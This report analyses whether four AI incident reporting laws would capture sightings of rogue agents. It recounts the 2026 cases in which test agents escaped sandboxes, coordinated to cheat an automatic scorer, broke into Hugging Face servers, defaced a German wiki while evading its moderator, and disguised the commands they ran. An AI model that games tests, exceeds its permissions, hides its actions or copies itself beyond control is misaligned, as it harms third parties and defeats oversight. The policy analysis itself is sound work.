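# Whether mandatory AI incident reporting laws would capture sightings of rogue agents

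## Agents operating on their own and the laws that might require a report

AI incident reporting laws require developers of certain AI models to notify a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with one of them. Four such laws cover, or will soon cover, the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the statutes that California, New York and Illinois adopted in 2025 and 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an overview from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as central to all three state laws. One danger legislators had in mind was an AI system escaping human control, which the agent incidents of 2026 have made a practical concern. But the laws don't necessarily require a report every time someone finds an agent operating on its own. Whether they do depends largely on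 who built the agent and whether it has hurt anyone by the time someone notices it.

### What it means for an agent to operate on its own

An agent is an AI model set up to take actions in computer systems over many steps. The model itself only turns an input into an output. An ordinary program passes it the task, carries out the command it returns (such as opening a file or sending a message), and feeds the result back to get the next command. This loop can run for minutes or weeks. It needs a computer to run the program, access to the model, and a way to pay for both.

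A rogue agent acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and against or beyond their instructions. Working unattended for a long time does not by itself make an agent rogue. Someone who gives an agent a task on Friday and reads the results on Monday did not supervise it over the weekend, but they could have stopped it at any point, and it did what they asked. Outsiders can't always tell the difference. A server that sends out thousands of break-in attempts may be running a rogue agent, or a criminal's agent that is following instructions. A "sighting" is therefore any observation, by a developer or an outsider, that suggests a rogue agent is at work, even if it later turns out to have another explanation.

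The term "rogue agent" does not come from the statutes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California law, defines twelve terms, and "agent" is not one of them. Agents fall under its definition of an AI model, a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The EU's definition of an AI system, which accompanies the text of the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, does mention "Agentic AI", but only under "other emerging AI technologies" in an annex of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk products.

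Where an agent can run, and who can stop it, depends on who holds the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Many leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can cut an agent off from its model by closing the account it uses. An agent running on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has no such account to close. A closed model could also get beyond its developer's reach through self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights to a place the developer does not control.

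### Why governments want to hear of it early

Early notice matters mostly because who can stop a stray agent depends on where it is running. While it runs inside its developer's network, the developer can shut it down alone. Once it runs on rented machines elsewhere, somebody has to find those machines, persuade or compel their owners to shut it down, and work out whether other copies exist. A public authority has to know about the agent before it can help by warning likely victims or bringing in the police.

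In the opening section of SB 53, California's legislature named loss of control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. It found that timely reports allow the government to "monitor, assess, and respond" when dangerous capabilities emerge. It also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The EU gives similar reasons for Article 73, one of the AI Act's two reporting duties. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists its aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. The draft guidance itself, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), adds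 that reports let national authorities take corrective measures in time.

Those aims do not all call for the same kind of report. Reports meant for accountability can wait until the harm is known and investigated, but early detection requires them sooner. For a rogue agent, the most useful report may well be one that arrives while nobody is hurt and the facts are still unclear. SB 53's findings show some of this tension. One ties incident reporting to the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, meaning what happens after release. In another, the aim is for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". A law written to track impacts after release may do little to alert authorities to such risks early.

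### Five kinds of sighting

Sightings differ in who makes them, where the model is running and who could switch it off. Five kinds, labeled A to E, cover most of this range.

(A) A developer finds its unreleased model acting outside its test environment, with nobody hurt. For example, a model being evaluated in a system its developer believed was sealed off finds a route to another machine on the company network and starts running commands there. The developer has the logs and the weights, and can shut everything down. Outsiders may never learn of the incident unless the developer tells them.

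(B) A developer finds a copy of its model's weights running on outside servers. Someone may have stolen the weights, or the model may have exfiltrated itself, and the first evidence may not show which. The developer cannot shut this copy down without the cooperation of whoever owns the servers, possibly in another country, and it cannot be sure that it has found the only copy.

(C) An agent built on a developer's paid service keeps working after its user has left, perhaps because the user lost interest, went out of business or died. The agent still has its passwords and a funded account. Closing the account would cut the agent off from its model, but the agent is hard to notice because its requests may look like any other customer's. This is also the kind of agent for which the term "rogue" is most open to dispute, because an agent last told to keep an online shop running is arguably still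 following that instruction.

(D) A hosting company or a victim finds an agent of unknown origin. The hosting company sees a customer's machine behaving oddly, and the victim sees an intrusion. Either may infer from the speed and style of the activity that an AI model is carrying it out, without knowing which model, who developed it or whether a person is directing it. The hosting company can disconnect the machine, but the victim can do little more than defend its own systems and tell someone.

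(E) A researcher finds an agent that runs on an open-weight model, earns money and rents its own servers. The agent can pay to keep itself running, and if one hosting company removes it, it can pay another. The model's developer may not know the agent exists and cannot stop it.

California's legislature recognized part of the problem with E. SB 53 focuses on the most advanced, or frontier, models, but the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Some open-weight models are frontier models under the statute, however, so whether the law applies depends partly on which model the agent runs on.

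### The four laws and their dates

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. It contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general models, to report such incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, along with all the other obligations on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026.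 During that first year, its AI Office, which supervises these models, relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems, meaning those for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list it among the postponed provisions. But the timetable does postpone Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. In December 2025, the Commission presented the amendment to member states in slides that circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission said that until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, and duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that label have no practical effect. Under the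 adopted European Union regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, they will generally reach a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Until December 2027, Article 55 is therefore the only one of the two duties that could produce a report about a rogue agent.

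California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the only one of the three state laws whose obligations are already in effect. The public has had little chance to see how it works in practice because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the duty to publish yearly anonymized figures doesn't begin until 1 January 2027.

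New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that she signed a separate amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026, and that it brought several key definitions into line with California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 nobody has to comply with its reporting duty yet.

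Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which is now *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly). It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but some duties start later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says many substantive obligations start in 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits start later, while most other provisions start on 1 January 2027. On that account, incident reporting also starts on 1 January 2027.

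California and New York both let a state authority designate a federal law or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's own reporting requirements. Wiley sees the New York act as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

### Who, what, when and to whom

Any reporting law must specify who has to report, which events they have to report, when the reporting period begins and who receives the report. A sighting of a rogue agent can fall outside the law on any of the first three points, and the choice of recipient determines whether a report reaches someone able to use it.

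All five duties fall on the makers of AI. In the EU, this means the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market. In the three states, it means the frontier developer, a category that depends on how much computing power went into training. The developer makes the discovery in sightings A, B and C, but in D and E it is made by someone else, who may not know whom to tell.

The EU requires reports of a "serious incident" and the states require reports of a "critical safety incident," and the definitions depend largely on harm that has already happened. The reporting deadlines are also hard to apply, because a sighting usually begins as a puzzling log entry rather than a recognized incident. California counts from when a developer discovers the incident. New York and Illinois also start the deadline when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has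 occurred, which leaves less room to wait for an internal investigation to finish.

The laws send reports to different offices. Article 55 reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Article 73 reports will go to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. Under the 2026 amendment, reports on many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model go to the AI Office instead. That may help, since the Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed authorities. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must notify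 both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

An agent may rent servers in several jurisdictions, so it matters whether one authority tells another. Under Article 73, national authorities in the EU must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident they learn of. California's authorities may pass a report to the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's office may share reports with other government agencies, but neither is required to.

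## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and a growing number of outsiders disclosed that agents from OpenAI's internal tests had been acting on other people's computer systems since May. Anthropic and Meta reported cases of their own. Reporting deadlines depend on when a developer discovers an incident, and in several of these cases that date is hard to determine.

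### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so some may have had no solution. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks set up a message board inside OpenAI's network. They then found a way onto the internet and began looking for material that would help them cheat.

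The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold some. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI reported in its technical account of the incident. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. But on 19 July the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

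Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI began stopping the test after an alert about odd activity on its own network, but it still had not connected the test to the attack on Hugging Face.

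The attack was linked to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found that account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and ten days after the agents first ran commands there. Neither company had identified the source of the attack until they compared evidence.

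Ten days is the most favorable count, however. Agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal OpenAI server since 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team observed instances of both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy use took the server down, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating.

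OpenAI admits that some of these signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. The signals also make the date of discovery debatable. The public learned of OpenAI's role about eight weeks after the first internal observation, 24 days after the June alarm, 16 days after the July alarm and one day after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face.

Even after that, OpenAI took time to shut everything down, although the agents ran on its own computers. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving this family of research models, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

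On 13 July, in one step of the attack, agents put a malicious RubyGem (a package of shared code written in the language Ruby) in the outside account, which belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They used the package to take over OpenAI's internal server again. OpenAI found no damage at Organization 1 beyond the misuse of that account. The main victim of this step was therefore OpenAI itself, so the step is a useful test of laws that define an incident by harm to others.

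### The outside investigation and its limits

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Many recognized that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway.

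The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran one command while appearing to run another. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But developers rely on the same kind of records to work out what happened, so an incident report can be no more accurate than those records.

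The terms of the investigation left out much of what a regulator would ask about. It covered 26 June to 13 July, focusing on the last week, so it excluded the first signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security failures went or how well the company had investigated them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. The researchers took no payment, and they wrote that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

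There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did in the second week of July, but the public has mainly OpenAI's word for what the company knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the company carried on as usual despite red flags. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

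### The German wiki

The second major case began before the first but came to light later. It involved DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming website that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents had permission to read the web but not to write on it. They first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026), a technology site that summarizes the researchers' findings. The agents used DseWiki as a message board to share answers to test tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

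A volunteer moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and started cleaning it up, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits in total, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages. The damage was a defaced website and many hours of volunteer work.

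Nobody publicly identified the edits as the work of AI agents until late August, when two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, went looking for unauthorized AI behavior. The agents were fairly easy to trace to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they had signed pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and that server logs pointed to a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters published the story on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful edit. The moderator had noticed the edits in June, contrary to Stanciuc's statement that nobody noticed before late August, but had no reason to suspect a rogue agent.

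It is less clear when OpenAI knew. Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down on 22 June, though the test runs may have ended on their own. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known of the case for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them and did not say when it had learned of the incident. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when the report had arrived.

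OpenAI attributed the difference in treatment to the kind of problem it thought it had. It had handled Hugging Face as a security incident and told the public within a day of making the connection. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had treated misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, mainly as a research question for its technical publications, and that before July it had published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. This explanation is plausible, but it should concern anyone drafting a reporting duty, because the same kind of behavior by the same company's agents reached the public after one day or after a press investigation, depending on which team was responsible for it.

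### More websites, and the notices of September

The wiki report led to a search for more cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, the group of independent researchers that had exposed the wiki case, soon found 12 more websites where OpenAI's agents appeared to have acted without permission. Other volunteers joined in, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them as continually finding new places where agents had gathered.

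The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for agent activity. On 5 October it announced that agents it believed were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits, mostly where ordinary readers would not see them, and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its data. It apparently noticed the outage at the time but did not connect it to agents, and looked for them only after others had published their findings.

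Duball reports that OpenAI's models also gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States, citing a New York Times article of 25 September for the American case. In Australia, the agent got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny dates that access to June and reports that the Australian authorities learned of it from an email. Neither account establishes who first noticed the access in the American case.

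By then OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity month by month, working backward from July. The review involved roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI began with cases where its models might have bypassed another organization's security or disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website by misbehaving. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September.

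The public got anonymized summaries. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the main kinds of activity: getting past access controls, using passwords others had left exposed, injecting commands into other people's systems, and "agent spam", OpenAI's term for unwanted posts on other people's sites. OpenAI also found 53 instances of agents posting users' images to image-hosting sites, at links the sites did not list publicly. It had most of the images removed. Hugging Face was the most severe case OpenAI had identified, but its review was still going on at the time.

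Other developers besides OpenAI had such cases. In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to Mission Local, the models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' production systems, the ones in everyday use rather than test copies. The Brussels Times mentions similar incidents at the Chinese company Alibaba.

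### Who noticed first

The table below compares the cases. Some rows may overlap, since an organization that found agents on its own site may also have received one of OpenAI's notices.

| Incident | First observer | Who traced it to a developer | Harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff had seen related activity in May | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's evidence, on 20 July | Control of servers; loss of passwords, code and some internal data | Police and public knew within 5 days, and knew of OpenAI's role after 10 |
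| RubyGems step of that attack, 13 July | OpenAI, 19–20 July | OpenAI | Control of an OpenAI server; misuse of a stranger's account | At most 44 days to public disclosure |
| German wiki, 24 May–2 July | A volunteer moderator, 2 June, who took it for spam | Von Arx and Byrd, late August | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | 103 days to public disclosure; EU informed by 7 September |
| Twelve more websites | Nightingale collective | Nightingale collective | Unauthorized access and posts | Public on 9 September |
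| Wikimedia, including activity in May | Wikimedia Foundation | Wikimedia Foundation, as a belief | Unapproved edits; possible part in an outage | Four to five months to public disclosure |
| Australian and US government websites | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorized access | US case public on 25 September; Australian access in June, public by 2 October |
| Anthropic and Meta tests | Unclear; the companies made the disclosures | Anthropic and Meta | Access to outside organizations' systems | Public within weeks of the July attack; dates of the events unclear |
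| Other cases in OpenAI's review | OpenAI, looking back | OpenAI | Varied; includes 53 user images posted online | More than 100 notices by 26 September; recipients mostly unnamed |

Outsiders noticed first in four of the eight rows, and OpenAI in two. This count may overstate how often outsiders were the first to know, rather than the first to speak up, because OpenAI's staff had seen its agents misbehaving weeks before Hugging Face saw anything, and some employees knew about the wiki before the public did. The sample is also skewed, because outsiders can find agents that write on public websites or break into their servers, but not those that stay inside a developer's network.

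Outsiders usually saw only a symptom. The wiki moderator saw spam, and Wikimedia had an outage. Hugging Face recognized an AI agent but could not tell whose it was. Outsiders could name OpenAI in the wiki case largely because the agents had used its name, which agents trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to do. In most cases, reliable attribution requires the developer's logs, so a law that relies on outside observers will tend to produce reports that don't identify who was responsible. A law that relies on developers works only if they connect events inside their network with damage elsewhere. OpenAI did not make that connection until 20 July, even with the help of a public announcement from the victim.

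Public authorities played little part in any of these discoveries. Hugging Face went to the police itself, and California's emergency office later said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

Where the disclosures identify the agents' origin, the agents came from developers' own training runs and tests, rather than from products customers were using. Most of these cases began as sightings of kind A, which the developer could have made on its own network, and became kind D when a victim or bystander encountered an agent of unknown origin. Whether a reporting duty would cover these incidents therefore depends partly on whether it applies to models that developers are still testing.

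None of these incidents is a documented case of kind E, an agent sustaining itself with no developer behind it. The agents in OpenAI's tests ran on computers OpenAI paid for, and they stopped when it ended their runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Those agents also came from major developers. The July attack showed some of the abilities an independent agent would need, such as finding working passwords, using outside accounts for storage and passing work to other agents, but it did not show an agent earning money, renting its own servers or running a copy of its own weights.

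## Which developers and models must report

All four laws sort models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU sets it at a tenth of that, 10^25, but lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. These tests are probably easy to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the law firm McDonald Hopkins expects the Illinois law to affect all three (*Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). The tests matter more when an agent runs on a smaller model, an altered copy or weights that nobody can trace.

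### What counts towards 10^26 operations

SB 53 covers foundation models, which learn from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. In AGORA's copy of the text, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks it tries, is a common way of teaching models to work as agents. A model that finishes its original run just below the threshold can cross it later, so its developer has to keep a running total.

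The total leaves out the computing used to run a finished model, so running more copies does not bring a model closer to the threshold, even though the agents in OpenAI's July test could do far more together than one agent could. The statute also doesn't mention distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a larger one. A developer could argue that its small model has its own, much lower total, even if most of its abilities came from a frontier model.

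A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when training begins. It is less clear whether a half-trained model is a frontier model, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with that many operations. But the statute also covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which would make little sense if no such model existed until training ended.

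The developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". This wording excludes the company's smaller models, so the developer would have to report harm caused by an agent running on a frontier model, but not the same harm caused by an agent running on a smaller one. California and Illinois encourage reports about other foundation models but do not require them, and New York's text doesn't mention them.

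The phrase is otherwise broad. The model doesn't have to be on sale, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The agent also doesn't have to be running on the developer's computers. The unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would meet this part of the test if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

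### Smaller frontier developers have the duty but face no fine

SB 53 also sorts frontier developers by revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, because it begins "a frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident", without the word "large".

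Several summaries give the impression that only large developers must report incidents. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists incident reporting among the duties of large developers. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the act as primarily placing requirements on large frontier developers, including regular reporting to the state. The law firm McDonald Hopkins similarly writes that the Illinois law "targets" large frontier developers. Clark Hill, also a law firm, however, lists incident reporting among the requirements for all frontier developers in Illinois, which matches the statute.

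The confusion may come from the penalties. California's penalty clause applies only to a large frontier developer that fails to report. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would break the law by not reporting a critical safety incident, but California couldn't fine it under SB 53. In New York and Illinois, too, the duty to report covers developers that the penalties don't.

Companies in this position are probably few, because a training run of this size is very expensive. The most likely example is a well-funded start-up with little revenue. A subsidiary of a large company would not be among them, since the test includes affiliates' revenue. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales rise sharply in March can remain outside the "large" category until the following January.

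New York now draws the same distinction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of compute. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, again places the duty to report incidents on "a frontier developer". The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and it also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing partnership in the state. Universities in other states are not exempt, though few universities anywhere could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

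The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires every frontier developer to report, with no academic exemption. In both Illinois and New York, a frontier developer must be a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization, so a model trained by a government laboratory would seem to fall outside their laws. SB 53 doesn't define "person".

### How a model comes under the EU duty

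The EU duty to report incidents under Article 55 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, regardless of revenue. A model can enter that category in two ways.

A model usually falls into the systemic-risk category by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), a model is presumed to have them once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. They can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but they have to supply the evidence, and their duties continue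 while the Commission considers it. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to take a model out of the category.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. This could cover a small but unusually capable model on which rogue agents had started to run. However, the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so designating a model after an incident would not make the provider's earlier silence unlawful. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, its duties date from when the model first met the condition.

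The argument about distillation is also weaker under the EU rules. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does with a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. This suggests that a smaller version distilled by the same provider would still fall under the reporting duty, though the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

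### A worked example

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's numerical weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

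Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is about 30% of the EU threshold and 3% of the states'. A model of the same size would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's 10^25 operations, and about 520 trillion to reach the states' 10^26. The estimate is rough, but Kimi K2 would still fall below both thresholds if the true figure were twice as high. The estimate also leaves out any later training, which would have to use more than twice as much computing as the original run for Kimi K2 to reach the EU threshold.

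Kimi K2 does not make Moonshot a frontier developer under the state laws, and the EU does not presume that the model poses systemic risk. If a researcher found an agent sustaining itself on Kimi K2 (sighting E), none of the four laws would require anyone to report it, however much harm it had done, unless the Commission had designated the model. If the agent ran on an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the model's developer could have to report it under all four laws.

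### Downloaded, modified and stolen copies

A developer that releases a model's weights keeps its duty to report under the state laws, because an agent running on an unmodified copy still pertains to the developer's frontier model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits an open-weight release. The person who downloaded the model and set up the agent has no duty to report because they did not train the model. The result is similar in the EU, where a company that puts a model on the market is its provider even if it gives the model away. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk.

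The developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident, because none of the laws requires whoever runs a copy to tell the developer about it.

It is harder to tell who must report incidents involving modified copies. Someone might download a frontier model and remove its safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning. That person wouldn't be a frontier developer in California or New York, where the term covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing. The original developer might still have to report, depending on whether the altered copy is still one of "its" frontier models. The statutes don't say how much someone else must change a model before it stops being the original developer's. A light modification probably isn't enough, but the answer is less clear if another company has heavily retrained the model and renamed it.

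Counting compute from more than one company could also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself. The second company might be a frontier developer, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run in the total. But it could argue that the definition of a developer refers to computing that "the person has used". On that reading, no frontier developer would be responsible for the finished model, even though it would be a frontier model.

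SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that this threshold is an indication of whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, it can use a fixed threshold instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview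 of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, that threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

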